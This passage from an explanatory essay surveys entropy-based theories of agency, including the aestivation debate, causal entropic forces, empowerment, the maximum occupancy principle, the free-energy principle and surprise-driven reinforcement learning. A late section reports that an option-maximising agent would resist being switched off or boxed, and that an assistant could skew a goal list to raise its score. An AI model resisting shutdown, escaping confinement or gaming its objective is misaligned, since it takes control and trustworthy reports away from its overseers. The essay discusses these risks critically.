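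In a small example, two blocks each have a heat capacity of one joule per kelvin, and one is at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. An ideal engine between them can power the erasure of bits and move the bits' entropy into the cooler block, until both blocks reach 250 kelvin. The blocks' entropy has then risen by 0.446 joules per kelvin, which equals the entropy of 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. Their total energy is unchanged, and the result does not depend on the temperature of the sky. The civilisation has used one bit of negentropy for each bit erased, and that ratio is the same in any era. Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* compares this to savings with no penalty for early withdrawal.

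When both blocks are at 250 kelvin, they can still run an engine against the colder sky, and here waiting does pay. For a store with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of bits it can erase against a sky at temperature T is

N = C / (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

For the two blocks together, this gives about 2 × 10²⁵ bits today and about 2 × 10⁵⁵ at the final temperature. A greedy civilisation that runs the engine now cools its blocks to 2.7 kelvin and gets almost nothing more as the sky cools further, because each small drop in temperature yields an amount proportional to the square of the drop. Halving the size of the drops doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total yield halves.

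The formula also shows that using the temperature difference between the blocks early doesn't reduce the total number of bits a civilisation can erase. A civilisation that kept one block at 400 kelvin and the other at 100 until the end could then erase 4.7 × 10²² more bits than one that had let them both reach 250 kelvin, but the second civilisation would already have erased that many. The model is crude, since real materials lose heat capacity as they cool, but it shows why a civilisation could use the difference today and still collect the bonus from its leftover heat later.

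Bennett and colleagues argue that even this leftover heat gives a civilisation little reason to sleep soon. It could trap some of the sky's radiation in a large insulated container and use it as another store for entropy. It could repeat this until it had taken all the matter within reach, and only then would it have to put entropy into radiation it doesn't control. On their account, a cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to take over as much of the universe as it can, including the cold and inert parts, so the cooling is a poor explanation for why the sky looks untouched.

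They also question whether erasure is the only source of entropy in computing. Running a computer at a finite speed produces a kind of friction, and the entropy this adds per operation is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. If errors arrive at a steady rate and must be corrected, an operation that takes time t produces a total entropy of a/t + bt, where a and b are constants. This total is lowest when t = √(a/b). A civilisation trying to produce as little entropy as possible would therefore compute slowly, but it would have no reason to delay starting.

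### Sandberg's side of the exchange

The disagreement predates the paper. In 2014, Hanson put the negentropy argument to Sandberg on a mailing list, and Sandberg (2014) replied in *for the fermi paradox fans* by asking, "How do I reversibly erase a bit?" He agreed that a reversible swap could move the bit into a blank memory, and that a store of angular momentum might also work. But he did not see how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the background radiation, and he suspected that preparing a store for future error correction would take more resources now than in a colder universe.

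The 2017 paper kept part of this answer. It notes that other ordered stores can be used for erasure in place of energy, but says that making one presumably takes work unless a civilisation finds one "naturally untapped". The disagreement is largely about that exception. Bennett and colleagues hold that today's universe is full of untapped stores, since stars, planets and gas clouds are all far from equilibrium with one another. Before publishing, they asked Sandberg whether they had summarised his argument fairly. He confirmed that they had, but this did not mean he accepted their objection. In the 2024 interview he again explains that one can swap an unwanted bit into blank memory, but that memory eventually fills up and the bit then has to leave as heat.

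Both sides agree that it fills up, but they disagree about how much room there is. The critics have the better case, because a universe with hot stars in a cold sky isn't full. The argument for waiting still applies to a civilisation that has already used all these differences. More practically, it also applies to a busy civilisation with poor insulation, which would leak heat to the sky at today's temperature and could not get the energy back. Bennett and colleagues say they have left out several complications, such as the limits of insulation and the slow exchange of heat with very thin radiation. They think it unclear whether any incentive to wait would survive a more realistic model of the universe.

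### What the saving is for

Everyone in this dispute treats negentropy as a resource to use up. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources and more computation, though they say these are not necessarily goals in themselves. Bennett and colleagues add that the same physics applies beyond computing. A civilisation devoted to moving matter into patterns for galaxy-sized art projects would face the same friction and the same choice about when to use negentropy to overcome it.

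How much negentropy an agent needs depends on what it wants. In the online discussion *Negentropy Overrated?*, one participant argues that space and time limit the total amount of computation more than negentropy does, because a reversible computer can reuse the same memory repeatedly. Another replies that this assumes a second run of the same computation has no moral value. Whether it does is not a question physics can settle, so physics alone can't determine how much negentropy is enough.

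The aestivation paper also mentions the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". If the sky went on cooling for ever and each joule kept growing in value, it would always be better to save a joule than to use it. The paper avoids the paradox because the temperature has a floor, so a civilisation that wants knowledge, happiness or art can eventually stop waiting. An agent that valued low entropy for its own sake would keep saving its fuel even at the lowest temperature, because it would count every use as a loss.

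## Maximising the entropy of possible futures: causal entropic forces

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour arises when a system maximises its path entropy, meaning the entropy of the futures it could still have up to some time horizon. For example, an agent with a full tank of fuel can still go to many places, while one with an empty tank has to stay where it is. More entropy is better on this account, but the system's present state may be very orderly.

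### A force towards open futures

The proposal extends an ordinary piece of physics. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more possible arrangements when the band is short. Physicists call this an entropic force, and it equals the temperature multiplied by the rate at which entropy rises with position. Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the form of that equation but count paths through the future instead of present arrangements:

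F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), taken at X = X₀

Here F is the force, X₀ is the present state and τ is the time horizon. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which path entropy rises fastest as the state changes, and how steeply it rises. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. S_c is the path entropy itself:

S_c(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path) ln P(path)

The sum runs over every path the system might take from state X during time τ. It is written as an integral because positions vary continuously.

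Suppose an agent stands between two corridor entrances that are a metre apart. The first corridor leads to two routes and the second to eight, and the routes within each corridor are equally likely. The first corridor has a path entropy of k ln 2, or 1 bit, and the second has k ln 8, or 3 bits. Path entropy therefore rises by k ln 4 over the metre, so the average force towards the second corridor is 1.39 kT_c per metre. If the horizon is too short to reach the point where the routes divide, each corridor offers a single path and there is no force.

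More routes don't always mean more path entropy. Suppose the floor of the second corridor slopes, so that 93 per cent of walkers end up on one route and 1 per cent on each of the other seven. That corridor's path entropy is then only 0.56 bits, so the force points towards the corridor with two routes.

The force also vanishes in a deterministic world, because only one path leads from each state. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore add random kicks from a simulated heat bath to the parts that the force acts on. The force pushes those parts toward states from which the kicks can lead to the most diverse futures.

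### Four simulations

The simplest simulation has one particle in a two-dimensional box. The force drives it to the centre, the point farthest from the walls, where random kicks can carry it along the widest range of paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer specified the walls and the kicks, and the shape of the box determines where the particle settles.

The second system is a cart with a hinged pole that hangs down at the start. The force acts only on the cart, yet the cart swings the pole up and balances it. A small push can send an upright pole to any other angle, while lifting a hanging one takes much more energy. A whirling pole would also reach every angle, but it would always turn in the same direction, which restricts its range of angular momenta. For the cart to balance the pole, the force has to be strong enough to lift it, and the horizon has to be longer than the time the pole takes to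 swing through a half-circle.

The tool-use puzzle has three discs. The force acts on a large disc, which can't fit into a tube where a small disc is stuck. Another small disc lies outside. The large disc knocks the loose disc into the tube, and the collision frees the trapped one, which the large disc can then push about. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the sizes so that only the loose disc could free the trapped one. They also measured path entropy over every moving part of the system, so freeing the trapped disc raised that entropy even though the force never acted on that disc.

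To test cooperation, Wissner-Gross and Freer put two discs in separate compartments and applied the causal entropic force to each one independently. Each compartment also held a light handle, and a string joined the two handles. When both discs pushed their handles down together, the string pulled a third disc within their reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer set the masses and drag so that a joint pull was far stronger than a one-sided pull. They started the discs at different positions, so that a disc that pushed too early would pull the string away from the other. The discs lined up first and then pushed together.

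The comparison with animals comes from tests in which chimpanzees, crows and elephants solve similar puzzles. A commenter in a 2013 LessWrong discussion, *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, objected that one can run such a simulation, see where the discs end up, and only then label them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. The labels do suggest that the large disc is hungry, but it would have freed the disc labelled as food whatever that disc was called.

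### Order now, options later

Maximising the entropy of possible futures can require an orderly present state, as it does for the balanced pole. The pole's angle stays within a narrow range, so its state entropy is low, and it stays there because many different movements could follow from that position. Similarly, keeping every tool on its hook lets a carpenter start many different jobs, most of which would take longer to begin if the tools were in a heap.

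The difference from physical entropy is even clearer with fuel. Burning a full tank in the yard would raise physical entropy by releasing a lot of heat, but the car could then go nowhere. An agent trying to keep its path entropy high would leave the tank full, for much the same reason that the civilisations in the aestivation argument save their energy.

*The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (Kovach, 2014) describes intelligence as a process that minimises entropy locally, whereas Wissner-Gross links it to maximising the entropy of possible futures. Kovach's entropy measures how uncertain a learner is about the right answer, which falls as it learns. He says that his result is similar to Wissner-Gross's, and the two are compatible because an agent that predicts its surroundings well can reliably do more things.

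### Empowerment

Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire had been working on a similar idea for years. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, studied a quantity called empowerment, which they had introduced a few years earlier. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could send, through the world, to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(A ; S)

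A stands for the agent's possible actions over a number of steps, S for what it senses afterwards, and I for the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When every action has one certain and distinct result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results. Klyubin and colleagues observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They also calculated empowerment for a cart and pole, where it is highest with the pole upright.

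In the corridor with eight routes, an agent free to choose its route has 3 bits of empowerment. If a turntable instead sends the agent down a random route whatever it does, the path entropy is still 3 bits, but the empowerment is zero. Empowerment is therefore closer than path entropy to what people usually mean by having options.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes the 2013 proposal as "a very similar action principle" with a thermodynamic motivation, whereas the motivation for empowerment is evolutionary and psychological. It also quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's rule for himself, to act always "so as to increase the total number of choices". In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who worked with Polani's collaborators called the two concepts essentially identical. The turntable shows that they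 aren't quite identical, although they often lead to the same behaviour.

Both quantities depend on a designer's choice of which differences between futures count. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, shows that the best position in a simple grid world can change when the agent's sensors change. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula includes a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

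### Does the equation produce the behaviour?

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the published equation gives no force for the box or the pole. Path entropy is the sum of the entropies of successive steps. If the random kicks have the same spread everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system starts, so the total has no slope to produce a force. For example, someone who takes ten steps along an endless line, tossing a coin before each to choose left or right, has 1,024 possible paths from any starting point. Walls make no difference if particles bounce off them elastically, because each bouncing path is the mirror image of one that would have carried straight on.

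This argument doesn't apply to the corridors, because the number of routes differs from place to place. Kappen also allows for two exceptions. Walls that absorbed particles could produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer say their walls don't absorb them. A force could also arise when an observer sees only part of the system, which might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. This second exception could also produce a force in the box. An observer who recorded where the particle ended up, but not how it was moving, would find up to one bit less entropy for a particle that started at a wall. The push towards the centre would then depend on which details the observer ignored, as the growth of entropy did in the baker's map.

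Even if the equation works as intended, thermodynamics does not imply that matter obeys it. Wissner-Gross and Freer report interesting behaviour only when kT_c exceeds the energy of the system's own motion. Lifting a metre-long pole with a mass of 100 grams takes about one joule, so T_c would have to be above 7 × 10²² kelvin. No part of the apparatus is that hot, and the "temperature" only sets the strength of the force.

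The science writer Philip Ball similarly notes that the researchers imposed the force on their particles, which had no physical reason to follow it otherwise. The paper suggests how something like it could arise in nature, since organisms that kept more futures open might survive changes better. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), Ball replies to the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had complained that the physics was "made up". He defends inventing a law to see what follows as normal practice in physics. But he came to share their doubts about the publicity. A video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, Entropica, claimed that its software could make money trading stocks, and Ball asked whether it had made money or had only done well in a simple simulated market.

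Wissner-Gross told Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) that he and Freer viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and that the software chose its own objective. Four small puzzles are little evidence for such a theory, and each came with complete rules for how its parts move. An agent has to know those rules before it can tell which futures are open. Wissner-Gross and Freer accept this, and suggest that real agents could learn a model of their world and sample possible futures from it. A few equations are enough to model a cart and pole, but building a model of a city might be most of what we call intelligence, and the force equation doesn't explain how to do it.

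### Choices that close options

Checkmate ends a chess game, so a player who wanted only to keep continuations open would avoid it, and might shuffle pieces for as long as the rules allowed. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross cites chess and Go as games in which good players preserve their freedom of action. But he also says that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins, which isn't quite the same thing. Suppose one move leaves 100 continuations, 90 of them wins, and another leaves 1,000 continuations, 100 of them wins. The program, whose goal is to win, would choose the first move, while an agent that counted futures would choose the second.

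People close options for other reasons too. Someone who promises to look after a friend's child on Saturday gives up many other ways to spend the day, and the promise is useful to the friend for that reason. A novelist has to settle on one ending. Some commitments open more futures than they close, as when a student gives up evenings for years to become a surgeon. Maximising future options over a long enough horizon would therefore explain part of this behaviour, but not why people keep a promise after it has stopped being useful to them.

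### The maximum occupancy principle

A group in Barcelona has developed the idea further, with variety in the present counting as well as variety later. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible. Food and safety matter only because they let an agent keep moving. They call this the maximum occupancy principle, and an agent that follows it maximises

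V(s) = expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [α H(action) + β H(next state, given the action)]

V(s) is the value of starting in state s, and H is entropy. The first term rewards unpredictable choices by the agent, and the second rewards unpredictable results. The weights α and β set how much each term matters, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

This agent doesn't always choose the corridor with eight routes. The table leaves out the discount γ and uses α = 1 and β = 0, so that only the agent's own choices count.

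| How the agent picks a corridor | Entropy of that choice | Average entropy of the next choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the one with eight routes | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| By tossing a coin | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The one with eight routes, 80 per cent of the time | 0.72 bits | 2.6 bits | 3.32 bits |

The last policy makes all ten routes equally likely, and no other policy has a higher total. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, had used the same proportional rule to predict how groups behave. They treat the rule as expressing an observer's ignorance, so the agents needn't be trying to maximise anything. In their example, eight agents face two doors, with four futures behind one and a single future behind the other, and nobody knows which is which. The rule gives a 17 per cent chance that all eight pick the same door, compared with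 less than 1 per cent if each tossed a coin.

Death is the worst outcome for a maximum occupancy agent, because a dead agent can only stay as it is and so gains no more entropy. Alex Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) that the agent's apparently purposeful behaviour depends on this built-in survival instinct. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if they measured the randomness of each choice relative to the number of actions available, death would be no worse than life, and the best policy would be to wander at random until the food ran out.

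### Mice, poles and a pet

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first put the maximum occupancy agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent could take nine actions at each step, stored up to 100 units of energy, used one unit per step, and gained ten from each visit to the food. In runs of 50,000 steps, it visited all four rooms. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and a random walker starved before it had explored much. When the maximum occupancy agent ran low on energy, it stopped varying its route and headed almost straight for food.

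In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse with a cat between it and its food. The mouse learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then get away to eat. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.

In this version of the cart-and-pole task, the run ends if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart hits the edge of its track. Unlike Wissner-Gross and Freer's pole, the maximum occupancy agent's pole kept swinging from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. Agents that maximised empowerment held the pole nearly upright. A state with many options has high empowerment even if the agent never uses them, whereas the maximum occupancy agent scores only by using its options.

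The group also trained a simulated four-legged robot without giving it a reward or the equations for how its body moves. It learned to stand, walk, jump and spin. This partly answers the complaints about toy settings and ready-made models, though learning is easier in a simulator, where the robot can fall thousands of times without damage, than on a physical robot.

### The 2026 comparison with active inference

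The agent in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) has to guess whether food is available, whereas the 2024 agents could see everything that mattered. Two food sources sit in opposite corners of a 25-square grid. Each fills and empties at random, and the agent can tell whether a source holds food only by going there. Between visits, the agent keeps a probability that each source is full, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plans using those probabilities. It stores up to 30 units of energy and gains 15 from a meal.

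They compared it with an active inference agent, which seeks outcomes its designers marked as preferred and also tries to reduce its own uncertainty. One setting controls how strictly that agent follows its best plan. As they raised this setting from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer but roamed less. The entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), equivalent to going from an even spread over 15 squares to an even spread over two.

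At a setting of 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions about equally randomly, but the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. It explored when its energy was above about 15 units and went for food when its energy was lower. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it could look only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote left out a ten-step version because it would have taken too much computing.

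The maximum occupancy agent maximises something close to roaming widely, so it is unsurprising that it roamed more widely than the other agents. The more interesting result is that it didn't die sooner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say their agent has no parameter to tune, although they chose to set β to zero. They also expect active inference agents to explore more in richer worlds, where uncertainty isn't concentrated around the food.

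### Other people's futures

In most of the experiments, the agent counts only its own possible futures. Suppose the door to the corridor with eight routes admits one person and then locks, and a robot reaches it at the same time as a woman who also wants to go through. Whoever goes first gets 3 bits of path entropy, and the other gets 1 bit. A robot that counts only its own futures will always go first. A robot that adds her entropy to its own gets a total of 4 bits whoever goes first, so it has no reason to let her through even if she is late for a train.

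Being switched off is the same as death to a maximum occupancy agent, so it would also try to stop anyone from reaching its off switch unless some other consideration outweighed this. Wissner-Gross told io9 that his theory predicts AIs may be "fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning that they would resist confinement. He recalled an early experiment in which an agent on a pogo stick found a pattern of bounces that broke the simulation.

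When io9 asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly, he replied that "we don't yet have a universal answer to that". He pointed to trading algorithms, which compete for scarce resources and seem to have grown indifferent to the human economy. He also said cooperation should emerge wherever it opens more futures than competition does, as in his puzzle with the string. But neither disc in that puzzle had anything to lose by helping. By his reasoning, cooperation would not protect people from an agent that could gain more futures by taking theirs.

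Changing whose entropy counts only partly helps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave one agent a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened and closed the pet's fence. With β at zero, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because working the lever was just one more available action. With β at 1, the pet's movements counted too, and the agent kept the fence open nearly all the time. They call this a basic form of altruism. But in another experiment, the same β term drew an agent towards a room where its actions had random effects. The agent with the pet values the pet's unpredictability, so it would value a pet that slept in one spot less than one that paced all day.

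An agent could instead maximise a person's empowerment, which at least measures what the person is able to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this can go wrong too. For example, a patient in bed may want water, heat, a nurse or a phone call. One control panel has a button for each of the four, which gives the patient 2 bits of empowerment. Another sets a lamp to any of 1,024 colours, which gives 10 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would install the lamp panel, which provides none of the things the patient may want.

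Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on what the person can achieve:

power = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

C is the probability that the person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. The sum runs over all the goals they might have, and the exponent z, which is at least 1, gives more weight to goals they can reach reliably. Four working buttons score 2 bits, and the lamp panel scores lower than any panel with at least one useful button. This measure would also detect crossed wires. If the water button called the nurse and the other three were also miswired, the patient's empowerment would still be 2 bits, but they could not reach any of the four goals.

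In random test environments, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures would be safe for an AI to maximise. They warn that, because someone has to choose the list of goals, an agent maximising the achievement measure could skew that choice to raise its score. The bedside assistant, for example, might drop the nurse from the list because nurses are often busy.

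## Agents trained to minimise or maximise surprise

Researchers have built agents that score each observation by how surprising it is. Surprise here is Shannon's −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the observation. If the model is accurate, the average surprise equals the entropy of the observations, so an agent that minimises surprise tries to keep this entropy low, and one that maximises surprise tries to raise it.

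### The free-energy principle

The best-known argument for minimising surprise comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has developed his free-energy principle since the mid-2000s. It starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep its body within narrow limits. Human body temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees Celsius, so a reading of 30 is very improbable and therefore very surprising in the technical sense. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* argues that because entropy is the average of surprise over time, organisms that minimise surprise resist the tendency to disorder. This resembles Schrödinger's account of what organisms eat, except that the entropy is now a property of what the organism senses. The organism still raises the physical entropy of its surroundings by giving off heat.

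Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, because an agent would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. Friston's agents instead minimise variational free energy, which can never be lower than the surprise:

F = E_Q[−log p(s, o)] − H[Q(s)] ≥ −log p(o)

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, and Q(s) is the agent's belief about the cause. The first term is the expected energy, which is low when the agent's beliefs favour causes that fit both the observation and its model of the world. The second term is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and neither term measures physical energy.

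Suppose a woman hears dripping at night. According to her model, rain drips from the gutter on 40 per cent of nights, a tap drips on 10 per cent, and the other nights are quiet. She expects dripping on half of all nights, so the sound has a surprise of 1 bit.

| What she believes | Expected energy | Entropy of her beliefs | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly rain | 1.32 bits | 0 bits | 1.32 bits |
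| Rain 80 per cent, tap 20 per cent | 1.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Rain and tap equally likely | 2.32 bits | 1 bit | 1.32 bits |
| Certainly the tap | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

Free energy is lowest when her beliefs match the evidence, which favours rain by four to one. It rises if she is certain of rain, or if she doubts it more than the evidence warrants. Changing her beliefs cannot bring it below 1 bit, the surprise of the sound itself. To lower it further, an agent has to change what it observes, as a cold person does by putting on a coat. Active inference is the theory that agents choose the actions they expect to result in the least free energy.

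The same objective therefore leads the agent to keep the entropy of its observations low and the entropy of its beliefs as high as the evidence allows. These aims are compatible because they apply to different things. For example, a doctor can want a patient's pulse to be steady while keeping an open mind about what caused their fever.

Planning brings in another entropy with a positive sign. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, describe an agent that tries to make its likely outcomes match its desired ones. They show that the value of a plan is then

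value = entropy of the outcomes + expected utility

where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's goals give it. They use this to explain why people like more variety when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars. If someone likes two bars equally, each has a utility of −1 bit. Always buying the same bar scores 0 − 1 = −1, while choosing at random scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the person's goals favour one car over another by 99 to 1, always choosing the better car scores −0.01 and tossing a coin scores −2.33.

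Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that this removes any conflict between minimising surprise and seeking novelty. It does, but only because the agent now minimises a mismatch between two sets of probabilities instead of surprise alone. That mismatch reaches its minimum of zero when the car buyer takes the worse car one time in a hundred, which most people would regard as a mistake.

### Entropy maximisation with a constraint

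Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that active inference, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle are all ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. In active inference, the agent spreads its beliefs as widely as it can while still explaining what it observes. Empowerment can be written as the entropy of an action's results minus the entropy of those results once the action is known, so the agent seeks many possible results that it can reliably control. For the agent on the turntable, both entropies were 3 bits, so its empowerment was zero.

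Simulations of the maximum occupancy principle treat death as the end of all variety, which Kiefer identifies as a constraint on a principle that appears to have none. A real body decays, and its scattered molecules can be arranged in far more ways than those of a living body. An agent that wanted to maximise the combined entropy of itself and its surroundings would therefore find death attractive. The simulated agents avoid death because their designers separated the agent from its world and counted the variety of the agent's actions.

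This is a good reason not to treat such agents as evidence that intelligence serves entropy in general. The unified description explains less because so much depends on the constraint. A gas in a sealed bottle, which nobody considers intelligent, also maximises its entropy subject to a constraint, the walls of the bottle.

### The dark room

A simple way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, silent room and stay there. People and animals don't behave that way, which critics of Friston call the dark-room problem. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses it as a conversation, in which Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, presents a dilemma. If an agent measures surprise by how often it has received each raw sensation, it should shut out sensation altogether. If it can interpret what it senses, the theory may fit any behaviour.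 For example, someone who arrives for a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch could stop being surprised by deciding that it is an athletics meeting.

Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. He distinguishes the entropy of the sensations, H(S), from the average surprise under the model the agent embodies, H(S|m). If a person's model gives light a probability of 99 per cent in any minute, each dark minute has a surprise of 6.6 bits, even if the darkness lasts an hour without varying. Evolution has given cave-dwelling animals a different model, so they stay in their caves. Friston admits that this is a tautology ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares it to the one in natural selection, where an animal is here because it is fit and is fit because it is here.

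Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They point out that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone lying in a dark room can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. A built-in prediction that one doesn't linger in dark rooms would solve it, but the same device could explain anything, such as people dancing because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as no explanation.

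Defenders of the theory gave two answers. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say an agent's predictions are optimistic. During a famine, the body still expects a healthy level of blood sugar, and the gap between the expected and actual levels keeps the animal looking for food. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, say an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will explore, because what it learns outside will improve its later predictions.

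Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply to the first answer that people would still leave the room if it had a drip and a thermostat to meet all the body's needs. Optimism could cover friends and hikes as well as blood sugar, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants, and the theory was supposed to do without separate desires. People also try to stop some of their own predictions from coming true. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash, whereas an agent driven to fulfil its predictions ought to drink more. They object to the second answer with the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-planned trip and has little time left to benefit from better predictions. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends Friston's principle, also rejects the word "optimism", since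 people can wish for bad outcomes, and relies instead on the point that surprise depends on a model.

That dependence explains why minimising surprise would not keep a human being in the dark room. But it also means that an agent's preference for a cave or a concert comes from its model, since the instruction to minimise surprise is the same in both cases. Kiefer observes that in computer simulations the built-in preferences work much like rewards that a designer has chosen. An artificial agent without such preferences, whose model contains only what it has seen so far, may stay in the dark room.

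### Television static

The opposite problem affects agents that maximise surprise. When a task's own reward is too rare to learn from, engineers often give the agent a reward for curiosity, called an intrinsic reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare this to a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, while a classmate does it for the grade.

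An agent whose intrinsic reward is only surprise may spend all its time watching television static. Every frame is new, and no amount of watching makes the next one predictable. The static takes a long time to describe but teaches the agent nothing. In simulations in *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), Shannon surprise over many observations rose without limit both during noisy exploration and when a system had stopped gaining new information, so it could not serve as a measure of learning.

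A common remedy is to reward the agent only for surprise that it can learn to avoid:

information gain = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the rules)

The second term is the surprise that would remain if the agent knew exactly how its world worked. Suppose an agent is in a room with a fair coin and a switch that is equally likely to be connected to a fan or to nothing. Tossing the coin and pressing the switch for the first time each have an expected surprise of 1 bit. If the agent knew the wiring, pressing the switch wouldn't surprise it, so the first press yields 1 bit of information and later presses yield none. Tossing the coin never yields any, because knowing that the coin is fair doesn't help the agent predict the next toss.

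Exact information gain is hard to calculate in a large world, so designers approximate it. One method trains several models to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. For television static, the models all learn to predict the same average grey, so their predictions soon match even though they are still wrong about every frame. Another method estimates how noisy each situation is and subtracts that estimate from the reward.

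### An early test of minimisation

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise in video games and simulated robots. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use it for comparison. The name is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and the reward for reaching a state s is

r = log p(s)

where p comes from a simple statistical model of the states the agent has seen so far in the current game. If a square on the screen has been filled in one frame out of ten, finding it filled again contributes −3.3 bits to the reward, while finding it empty contributes −0.15. The agent also receives a summary of this model as an input, so that it can plan for how its experience will change what surprises it.

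The method worked well in Tetris, where blocks keep falling whatever the player does. Careless play builds up one unfamiliar pile after another, while clearing rows keeps the board nearly empty and therefore familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly without receiving any reward from the game. Agents rewarded for novelty made increasingly varied piles and lost. In two games based on *Doom*, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained the same way learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while those rewarded for novelty jumped off.

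Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they were unstable, meaning that new things happen even if the agent does nothing useful. Their example is a robot in changing weather, which can make its surroundings more predictable by building a shelter. Building is unfamiliar at first, so the robot's surprise has to rise before it can fall. To measure stability, they compared each agent's entropy with that of random play. In Tetris, the minimiser lowered entropy by 11.9 units on their scale, while a novelty seeker raised it by 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the minimiser lowered it by 2.9 and the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2. They expected their method to do badly on most Atari games, which lack the clear gap they found in Tetris.

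Even in an unstable world, minimising surprise may require some curiosity. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and the doors to a safe room change places from game to game. On its own, the surprise-minimising agent did not explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a reward for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, so it met more surprise at first but much less once it was safe. This supports part of the answer from Seth and colleagues, since exploring now can reduce surprise later, but the agent needed the separate reward to learn this.

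### Letting the agent choose the sign

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that chooses whether to minimise or maximise surprise. At the start of each game, the agent selects either the SMiRL reward, log p(s), or its opposite, −log p(s), and keeps it until the game ends.

The choice is an example of a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler with two machines has to balance playing the one that has paid better so far against learning more about the other. Hugessen and colleagues used a standard rule that picks the option with the highest average payoff plus a bonus, which is larger for an option the agent has tried less often. They could not use the game's score as the payoff, because the agent was supposed to learn without it. They used

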